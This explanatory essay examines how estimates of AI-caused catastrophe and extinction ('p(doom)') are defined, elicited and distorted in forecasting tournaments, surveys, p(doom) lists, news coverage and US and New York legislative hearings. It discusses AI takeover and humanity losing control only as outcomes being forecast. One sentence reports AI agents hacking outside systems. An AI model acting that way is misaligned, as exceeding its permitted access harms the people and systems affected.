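The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Someone could truthfully report that participants put the risk from AI this century at 12% or at 0.38%. The first figure is 32 times the second, partly because it comes from a different group and partly because it is for catastrophe, a much wider outcome than extinction.

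The choice of outcome also changes how AI compares with other dangers. Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Their forecasts also give two valid figures for AI's share of extinction risk. AI's 0.38% is a little over a third of the 1% they gave when asked separately about extinction from any cause, but four-fifths of the 0.47% they gave for all the named causes, adding up the medians.

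Participants who gave low figures argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to seek them out. They also pointed to the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI. Those who gave higher figures emphasised how fast AI had recently improved and how many ways it might do harm. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

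The outcomes so far can't settle the matter, because 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* have known answers, and all 38 are short-term questions on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The organisers also surveyed the public, and the results suggest that the way people write down a probability can greatly affect the number they give. In the first survey, 912 college graduates answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

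The organisers then surveyed people from the same sample again, this time first showing them ten examples of other probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million.

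For extinction from all causes, the estimate of 1 in 15 million is 750,000 times lower than the estimate of 5%. For extinction from AI alone, 1 in 30 million is 600,000 times lower than 2%. Comparing 5% with 1 in 30 million mixes up the two risks, because the 5% covers all causes and the 1 in 30 million covers only AI.

The usual explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or already has in mind. A request for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% rather than 0.00001%. After reading about lightning and presidents, the same person may put the same feeling at one in several million.

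Anchoring could have distorted either answer. The examples may have corrected people who had never thought about tiny probabilities, or pushed their answers far too low. Jean-Marc Salotti estimated in 2022 that an asteroid large enough to cause extinction has about a 1 in 300 million chance of hitting Earth in the next century. If the total risk of extinction were 1 in 15 million, all the other dangers combined, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, would be only about 19 times as likely as the asteroid to end humanity. That total seems implausibly low, but this doesn't show that the 5% estimate is correct.

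The new "1 in X" format may also have confused some people, because a bigger number means a smaller risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes take a larger denominator to mean a larger chance. If some very worried respondents made that mistake and wrote a huge number, they pulled the median risk estimate down instead of up.

If AI researchers' answers are equally fragile, their median of 5% could mean almost nothing. Grace, who leads the researcher survey, gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' FAQ. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many of her respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe they all meant a minuscule chance. As far as she knew, researchers had observed the effect only once. If the effect came from not thinking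 about small probabilities, people who had thought hard about the subject should give lower answers, but in her survey they gave similar or slightly higher ones.

Her first argument works well against rounding but less well against anchoring, since someone can choose 5% simply because it feels low. The public survey shows that a group's median can be 5% in one format and minuscule in another. Her point about the higher answers is stronger. The tournament also gives her some evidence, because superforecasters answered in percentages and still gave a median of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030. A percentage scale evidently doesn't stop practised forecasters from giving tiny numbers. titotal reports in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI experts' estimates of near-term extinction ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

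AI experts may still be vulnerable to other anchors. A commenter on the tournament's results pointed out that the background material for participants listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. That list might have influenced the experts' estimate of 3%. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the change of format would have affected experts and superforecasters less than the public, because many experts already had firm views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect much smaller than the public's could still reduce an estimate a thousandfold.

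Nobody can say how much of the public's drop came from the "1 in X" format and how much from the examples, because the organisers changed both at once:

| | Answer in percentages | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the examples | 5% | no result |
| With the examples | no result | 1 in 15 million |

A replication would have to fill all four cells, randomly assigning different people to each. It should also vary the examples. One commenter suggested pairing "1 in X" with more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of death in a car crash (1 in 100). If the answers stayed close to 5%, the rare examples would be the main cause of the drop. Questions about risks with known frequencies would show which format produces more accurate answers, and a simple test could identify people who had read X backwards. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also,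 we're hiring!)* lists better ways of asking for low-probability forecasts among the institute's plans.

Critics of precaution sometimes object that if tiny probabilities of enormous disasters count, they could be used to forbid almost anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is a fair reply to an expert who says 3% and means it, but it fails for anyone whose considered estimate is 1 in 30 million.

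### Which precedents count

After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes their eight weeks of reading, discussion and forecasting in spring 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

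The concerned participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so "experts put the risk at 20%" would be a misleading summary.

The definition of existential catastrophe was also much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's. It covered extinction and a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems govern billions of comfortable people wouldn't count. The 20% therefore can't be compared with Christiano's 46% for lasting harm.

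The two groups reasoned from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as humans driving large mammals to extinction on most continents. The concerned group also put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics tended to distrust as a guide to the future.

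Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One thought the difference followed from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can just point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will come. Another replied that this doesn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The second commenter was also relying on a base rate, with past arguments as the reference class.

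A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance in the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that something which hasn't happened in n periods will happen in the next one at 1/(n + 2). Humans have survived roughly 3,000 centuries, which gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next century. They have survived about eight decades with nuclear weapons, which gives 10% for the next decade. They have spent no decades alongside superhuman AI, which gives 50% for the first such decade. None of these is a sensible estimate of AI risk, and the 50% reflects only a complete lack of data. But the same formula and the same record of survival produce anything from 0.03% to 50%, depending on which periods one counts. People would also see an unbroken record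 however dangerous the past had been, because they could only look back on it if humans had survived.

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches a similar conclusion about extinction in general. Anything that could cause it has either been very improbable historically or has no precedent, so the risk is deeply uncertain. Scientists can at least estimate how often asteroids strike by counting craters on the Moon.

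### A longer horizon and wider outcomes

The two groups' estimates in the follow-up project were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The bad outcomes included human extinction caused by AI, whether intentionally, accidentally or through misuse; the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI; and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

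The concerned group's figure was 167 times the sceptics' in the first comparison but only a third higher in the second. Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the time span and the outcomes, so we can't tell from these figures which change did more to narrow the gap.

A survey after the tournament is a partial test, because it extended the horizon without adding outcomes. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' median was 6% for extinction by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while the superforecasters' was 1% and 3%. Between the two dates, the ratio of the medians fell from 6 to 2.3, but the gap only shrank from 5 percentage points to 4. The longer horizon seems to bring the groups closer, but only 23 experts answered.

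The longer time span probably doesn't fully explain the sceptics' 30%. If that risk were constant over the thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, which is still more than 20 times their 0.12%. The remaining difference must come from the wider range of outcomes or from an expectation that the risk will be much higher in later centuries. The sceptics did expect the important changes to come late. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But for the year AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median forecast was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

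The similar totals may also conceal different expectations, since one group could expect mainly extinction and the other mainly misery.

Someone can give a low number and still be concerned. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the risk from AI, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity.

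## How news reports change the estimate

Christiano published his breakdown on 27 April 2023, largely to clear up misreadings of the figures he had given on a podcast. On 3 May, three news outlets reported the podcast figures without mentioning the breakdown.

### Christiano's two podcast figures

The hosts of Bankless, a podcast that mainly covers cryptocurrency, asked Christiano how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. He put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at something like 10–20%. According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end* (2023), he also said he expected a less sudden change than Yudkowsky did, with roughly a year between AI systems that are "a pretty big deal" and much faster change. On that view, he said, a lot of things may feel like AI problems because they happen very shortly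 after people build AI. He thought the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be as high as 50/50.

So the 10–20% was his answer about one scenario, and the 50/50 also covered other things that might go wrong while technology changes quickly. Both figures fit the breakdown, which gives 11% for most people dying because of a takeover, 22% for any takeover, and 46% for irreversible damage to humanity's future. On the podcast, he probably used "doom" to mean something like the last of these, but he didn't define it in the passages that journalists quoted.

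The wording began to change before the episode was widely available. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman, who had heard the answer himself as one of the two hosts, told Bankless subscribers that Christiano saw a 10–20% chance of misalignment leading to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race". His version leaves out the takeover, the deaths and the 50/50. That phrase could also describe a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, and Christiano's figure for takeovers of all kinds was slightly above that range.

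Bove's headline of 3 May was the fairest of the three because it gave the 10–20%, the takeover and the deaths. The article itself was less clear. It quoted the 50-50 figure first and the 10–20% straight after, reversing the order in Business Insider's account, and left out the remarks about fast change that connect the two. Readers could easily conclude that Christiano had contradicted himself or that the second figure corrected the first. Bove also introduced the quotations as a warning about "the near future", but Christiano had counted from the arrival of human-level AI without saying when he expected that.

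Business Insider ran a good article under a poor headline. The headline kept only the 50% figure and the word "doom", and left out that the figure depends on human-level AI.

The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* left out the 10–20%. Of Christiano's two figures, only that one referred to deaths, so readers could not check what "doom" meant, and the article said he saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". It did explain that the 50/50 chance applied once AI reached human ability. The headline also gave the number extra authority by calling Christiano ChatGPT's creator. He had worked on training methods for language models at OpenAI, but he left in 2021, more than a year before the company released ChatGPT.

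TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* took its quotations from Business Insider and applied the 50% to "the doom of humankind". But further down, the writer noted that Christiano gave only a "relatively small chance" to most people dying, with 20% as the worst case. Anyone who read that far would have understood him better than readers of The Independent.

News reports repeated the figure in April 2024, when the US Department of Commerce appointed Christiano to the leadership of its AI Safety Institute. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) said he had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would doom humanity. A day later, Fudzilla's *US AI Safety Institute hires a doomer to run things* (2024) said he had "gone on record" with a 50% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

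Neither podcast figure supports that claim. Fudzilla quoted both figures later in the same article, but reworded the quotations. Christiano had spoken of the most likely way "we die", which Fudzilla changed to "we kick the bucket". It also changed "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level" to "once you've got AI systems on par with humans", which removed the only indication of the time period.

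| Version | Figure | Outcome | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first figure | 10–20% | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | none stated | none stated |
| Christiano's second figure | up to 50/50 | "doom" | human-level AI exists | shortly afterwards |
| Hoffman | 10–20% | a catastrophic outcome for the human race | none | none |
| Bove, headline | 10–20% | kept | none | none |
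| Business Insider, headline | 50% | "doom" | dropped | dropped |
| The Independent, headline | 50% | "doom" | dropped | dropped |
| The Independent, text | 50/50 | destruction of humanity | kept | once AI reaches human level |
| TechRadar, headline | 50% | doom for humanity | dropped | dropped |
| SiliconANGLE, opening | 50% | doom for humanity | dropped | dropped |
| Fudzilla, opening | 50% | AI wipes out humanity | dropped | dropped |

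Most of these versions drop the condition, but changing the outcome distorts the estimate more. If human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving, roughly the median LEAP expert's estimate, a conditional 50% becomes an unconditional 40%. If the outcome is changed to extinction within the decade, Christiano's figure falls to 20% at most, or 11% if AI also has to take over.

Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano* page lists his p(doom) as about 10–20%, while a widely consulted public list has 50%. He gave both figures in the same podcast conversation, in answer to different questions, but anyone who found both would probably assume that one was out of date.

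### Hubinger's ten years

Hubinger's September 2026 estimate was more specific from the start, because he named the outcome and the period himself. He was replying to Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes both posts at length. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and wrote that he personally thought "it is >10% within the next decade". He added that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

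The two posts use similar phrases for different periods. "The end of the decade" means about 2030, while ten years from Hubinger's post ends in September 2036. Coxon also gave no percentage for his date.

Much of the coverage was accurate. FOX LA's headline included the figure, the outcome and the time period, as did Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The BBC report that readers found through Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) included all three in its first sentence. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left out the time period.

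Several of these outlets combined Hubinger's two sentences and reported a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone. Read literally, that is the probability that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is at least as high as the probability that it does. The sentences are easy to combine because Hubinger's "it" comes directly after a sentence about what AI could do. The combined wording probably misled few people.

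Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, also changed "over 10%" to "10%" and said in the summary that the risk applied "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not set. Hubinger had written that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he still gave more than 10%. Estimates that assume no precautions tend to be much higher than overall ones, so a reader of Maxwell's summary could reasonably think that Hubinger's overall estimate was well below 10%.

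The time period was the easiest part of the estimate to lose. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the text but "within the decade" in the line under the headline, which can suggest 2030. Chen (2026) went further in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a small AI news site, by combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributing the result to Coxon, though Chen's summary points under the headline attribute both remarks correctly.

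The same slip appears in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). The article quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" exactly, but a few lines later describes the estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year, which adds up to 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would require about 2.4% a year, more than twice as much. Hubinger didn't give a figure for 2030, but his could be higher than 4.4%. He may not expect a constant risk, since he thinks recursive self-improvement is already happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

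| Version | Figure | Outcome | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | over 10% | AI kills all humans | none stated | next decade |
| Tom's Hardware, headline | more than 10% | kept, with "could" | none | next 10 years |
| FOX LA, headline | over 10% | kept | none | next decade |
| CBS News, headline | more than 10% | kept, with "could" | none | dropped |
| Maxwell, headline | 10% | kept | none | 10 years |
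| Maxwell, summary | 10% | kept, with "could" | "without proper safeguards" added | "in the future" |
| The News International, subheading | over 10% | kept, with "could" | none | "within the decade" |
| Chen, headline | 10% | kept | none | by 2030 |
| Shendruk, restatement | over 10% | AI destroys us | none | by 2030 |

Shendruk's main argument doesn't depend on the date. She calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and objects that the speaker's reputation takes the place of data. But a reader who trusts her version will think Hubinger's forecast expires at the end of 2030, more than five and a half years too early.

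Accurate quotation doesn't answer every complaint either. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, reports Hubinger's number, outcome and period correctly but still thinks he shouldn't have given the number. Gold argues that most non-technical people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic and take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has a record of predicting AI-caused extinctions. This is a fair point, since Hubinger had written "I personally think", and a headline that ends with "Anthropic researcher says" includes his employer but not the word "personally". It would be a stronger reason to withhold the number if doing so made people defer less to his job title. He had the same title when he wrote his other sentence, that AI could kill all humans, without indicating how likely he thought that was.

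People arguing over Hubinger's post also referred to outcomes that nobody could identify. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and asked what outcomes could be similarly bad. The words in brackets resemble "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the AI Impacts survey, but are vaguer. Several journalists had already left the survey's version out of their reports.

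### Amodei and Hinton in the lists

Journalists covering the story looked for other people's estimates to set beside Hubinger's. Axios wrote in its article on the extinction debate that leading figures in AI had echoed his position for years, citing Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%", and Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly".

The figures on that list don't support any ranking, though a reader would rank Amodei as the most worried and Hubinger as the least. Suppose Amodei gives 25% to things going really badly and 5% to extinction within ten years, while Hubinger gives 40% and 12%. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 25%.) Hubinger would be more pessimistic on both questions, but the list would still show 25% for Amodei and "over 10%" for Hubinger because it uses their answers to different questions.

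Amodei's wording is vague enough that others can interpret it differently. In the quotation from his 2025 Axios interview, he doesn't mention anyone dying. Axios's guide to p(doom) gives his estimate as a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and lists Amodei's as 10–25%. Depending on which of these they read, people could therefore think he gives much the same probability to a bad future, a catastrophe or human extinction.

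Musk's number also changes between reports. One of the Axios articles gives it as "as high as 20%", the other as "around 20%", and Shendruk's table as 10–30%. The 20% figure looks like a maximum in the first article, but it is a central estimate in the second and the middle of a range in the table.

Hinton's 10–20% has a similar problem. One Axios article applies it to human extinction. The other calls it his p(doom), a few lines after explaining that some people use "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Calling a figure reasonable is weaker than offering it as his own, but it suggests that he finds around 10% plausible for extinction in particular.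 Semafor's report gives no time period for the risk.

Christiano was the other pioneer in Semafor's headline. Semafor quoted his warning that "most people could die" but left out the two conditions that Axios printed with it: that superintelligence is built without more robust alignment, and that control is permanently lost. He was also talking about most people, so he hadn't reaffirmed a warning about extinction. Semafor reported another part of his statement more fully, in which he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which by itself is a warning about disempowerment.

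The Axios guide also prints a chart of experts' estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, with dangerous AI capabilities ranked first at 21.5%. The caption keeps the period and the condition that current business practices continue. But the chart appears under the headline "Here's how AI could kill us all", although $100 billion of damage counts as a catastrophe in the study it comes from, by Saeri and colleagues. A hurried reader could take 21.5% as the chance that AI kills everyone, and nothing in the caption would correct that mistake.

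### One column for forty people

Lists of p(doom) values make this habit a standard format. The public list that has Christiano at 50% puts the numbers for about forty people in a single column, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% or more. Seven of the entries show how little some of these numbers have in common.

| Person | Entry | What it refers to |
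|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving | 50% | Doom if someone creates superintelligence |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A catastrophe, allowing for the chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive within a decade |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | Any disaster in which AI plays a causal role, depending on the definition of doom |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | The views on AI takeover that he considers reasonable, if very powerful AI arrives soon |
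| Sam Altman | above 0% | A risk "big enough to take seriously" |
| Paul Christiano | 50% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI |

The entry for Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, comes from his remark that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that such AI comes very soon. That range is his limit on how confident other people should be, not his own estimate. Aaronson's range instead reflects different meanings of doom, so he could be quite sure of his answer under each of them. Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave no number, and "above 0%" could mean anything from one in a billion to near certainty.

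Bengio, a Turing Award winner, appears far less worried than Irving. But Bengio's 20% already allows for doubts about timing. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within a decade, and put the chance that AI or its human users would then turn it against humanity at more than 50%. If his 20% covers only futures in which human-level AI arrives in that decade, it becomes 40% once its arrival is assumed, and the gap with Irving shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10. Their conditions still differ, since human-level AI is not superintelligence. (Bengio's two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so he must also have allowed for something else, such as the attack failing.)

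The lowest entry on the list is for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at below 0.01%, with his remark that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Salotti estimated the chance of such an asteroid at 1 in 300 million over a century, which is 30,000 times smaller than 0.01%. The entry and the remark can both be correct, because the entry is only an upper limit, but the remark, combined with Salotti's estimate, would put LeCun much further from everyone else than 0.01% does.

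Footnotes supply many of these details, but they also contain mistakes. The footnote for Christiano correctly says that his 50% means lasting harm and that his figures partly overlap, but it gives 20% for "human extinction", when that was his figure for most humans dying. Dates can also mislead. The list dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, which is when someone last consulted the source, a May 2011 interview on LessWrong.

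A list like this is good evidence that many prominent people take the risk seriously, and its links let readers look for the original remarks. It can't support an average or a ranking, or show that opinion has shifted between two dates. Journalists on a deadline are likely to copy the column into an article, where there is seldom room for the footnotes.

### The lowest number in the range

Most of the examples so far make estimates sound worse than they were. But Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the commenter who thought Carlsmith's 5% far too confident, argued that writers in the effective altruism community had long given the public numbers that were too low. He made this argument in the discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

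Bensinger's first example was a 2016 sentence in which Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This estimate was about when such AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. Someone whose best guess was 40% could truthfully have written the same sentence. A writer may choose a lower bound because it is easier to defend and already high enough to justify acting. Bensinger objected that readers never learn the real estimate and "come away anchored to the lowest number" in the range.

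Hubinger's "over 10%" is a lower bound, but Maxwell's headline gave it as "10%". The Axios guide to p(doom) opened with an even lower bound, reporting that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That phrase covers a chance of one in a trillion as well as one over 10%.

Bensinger's second example was 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 estimated a 1–10% risk of "a severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within a century. He believed that more than 80% of specialists put the risk of existential catastrophe alone above 10%. Severe catastrophes include existential ones, so if he was right, most specialists' estimates were above the published range. He accepted that AI is hard to forecast, but thought this was a reason for a wider range, since "uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism".

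The logic is sound, but his claim about the specialists rested on private correspondence. Another commenter doubted the claim and offered to bet against it. Carlsmith said it conflicted somewhat with what he had found when he consulted specialists himself, and pointed out that people who choose to work on AI safety aren't a neutral sample. The example shows how a range could mislead, but it doesn't establish that this range did.

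Journalists can also lower an estimate without a number to prompt them. According to Bensinger, the original draft of *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano's 2019 essay, led some journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent takeover was relatively low. Four years later, much of the press reported that Christiano predicted a 50% chance of doom.

Carlsmith agreed with part of the complaint. He thought it was cautious to look at the higher estimates when deciding what to prepare for, and he considered revising his report to make them more prominent. But he wanted to keep that separate from his best guess. He argued that raising a best guess for safety's sake would mislead readers, just as lowering it to avoid sounding alarmist would.

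## How policymakers and forecasters use the number

Christiano's "50%" was also linked to a dispute inside the US government. In March 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement science agency, reportedly planned to give him a senior post at its new AI Safety Institute. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists threatened to resign over the plan. The article relied on at least two anonymous sources who, it said, had direct knowledge of the situation.

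The article reported that employees objected to Christiano's ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, a view that gives priority to humanity's long-term future. They feared these ties could compromise the institute's objectivity. The article doesn't mention 50% or any other probability.

The number entered the story a week later, when The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described a mutiny by staff who had discovered that the candidate saw a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. The article added that such views had contributed to the controversy. This account changed the reported motive, turned "doom" into extinction, and dropped the condition attached to the estimate, although a post by Shapira on the same page gave a 50% chance of doom "once AI systems are human-level intelligent".

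NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* officially announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety in April. The news report behind Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* was more careful than The Daily Beast. It called VentureBeat's story controversial, mentioned the two anonymous sources, and said staff opposed the hiring "seemingly because of" his views.

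In the discussion under *NIST staffers revolt against expected appointment*, one reader saw nothing in the original article to support its headline and questioned whether the sources worked at NIST. Another replied that a threat to resign is concrete. Someone at NIST may well have objected to the 50% estimate, which had been in the press for ten months, but VentureBeat's report isn't evidence that anyone did.

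### Extinction odds in Congress

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked attendees of an AI forum in December 2023 for their p(doom), the Daily Beast reports. A month earlier, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had given hers as 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recount in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that Khan considered this optimistic, which bewildered experts. The two computer scientists would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousandth of Khan's. If Khan meant extinction, a 15% chance amounts to more than a billion expected deaths.

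In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI in the Capitol and asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "wipes out humanity". The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows that both experts who answered with a number changed the question. MIT physicist Max Tegmark thought the risk was a lot higher than 20%, but he meant the risk of ending "civilization as we know it" if AI goes completely unregulated. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put the risk above 50% if nobody does anything.

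Krueger also told Sanders that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction "or something equivalently bad", keeping the wider category that many journalists had dropped. But "most" is generous, because in AI Impacts' 2023 survey a majority of respondents (51.4%) gave a chance that high on only one of the three versions of the question.

Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reported that all four panellists thought Hinton's odds were not overstated. The transcript supports this for three of them, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, who agreed without giving a number. Sanders asked the fourth, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, about international cooperation instead, and Xue never discussed the odds.

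The New York City Council heard further estimates in October 2026, at a hearing on a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports the testimony of Coxon and of Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. The table lists their estimates alongside those from the Capitol.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, as Sanders worded it | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | none |
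| Tegmark | a lot higher than 20% | end of civilisation as we know it | completely unregulated AI |
| Krueger | over 50% | not restated, probably extinction or something equivalently bad | nobody does anything |
| Coxon | "more likely than not" | humanity loses control of AI | the current path |
| Turner | "roughly one in three" | AI takeover | none |

None of these statements includes a time horizon, and only the first is clearly about extinction. Coxon told the council that losing control "could end in human extinction", but didn't say how likely he thought that was. His estimate and Turner's may not conflict, because humanity could lose control in ways that Turner wouldn't call a takeover. Gioino's headline reports Coxon fairly, since it keeps his words and the outcome he was estimating. According to the same article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta couldn't tell the council how big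 the risk is.

In Washington, lawmakers' interest rose sharply in September, after Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10%. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) printed that estimate alongside lawmakers' reactions and included the outcome and decade it referred to. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described members "frantically seeking answers" but left out the percentage. It also quoted Samuel Marks's warning about extinction without the words "or similarly bad outcomes", which Common Dreams kept.

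The influence of the number itself is hard to judge. Reuters noted that the warnings followed cases in which AI agents had hacked outside systems, which would have worried lawmakers anyway. A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI.

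Sanders invited senators of both parties to a briefing on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists Hinton, Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as the speakers. Because the briefing was private, the public can't check which odds the senators heard or what outcome those odds referred to.

A week later Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Its legal test doesn't depend on any probability. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across many tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". One supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, used a third category when he said that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe" (Cappelletti,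 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

A debate about human extinction within ten years led to a bill about human disempowerment at any time. Lawmakers have good reason to want to prevent both. But Hubinger's "over 10%" understates the risk the bill addresses, unless he thinks humanity can't survive losing its power.

### What a decision needs from a probability

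The other proposals in Congress address different dangers. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems, which might help against an AI that acts on its own but would do nothing about a terrorist whose AI is following instructions to help design a pathogen. Semafor reports that Senator Ted Cruz has been working on a bill about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A senator who knows only that an expert's p(doom) is 10% has no basis for choosing between the two bills.

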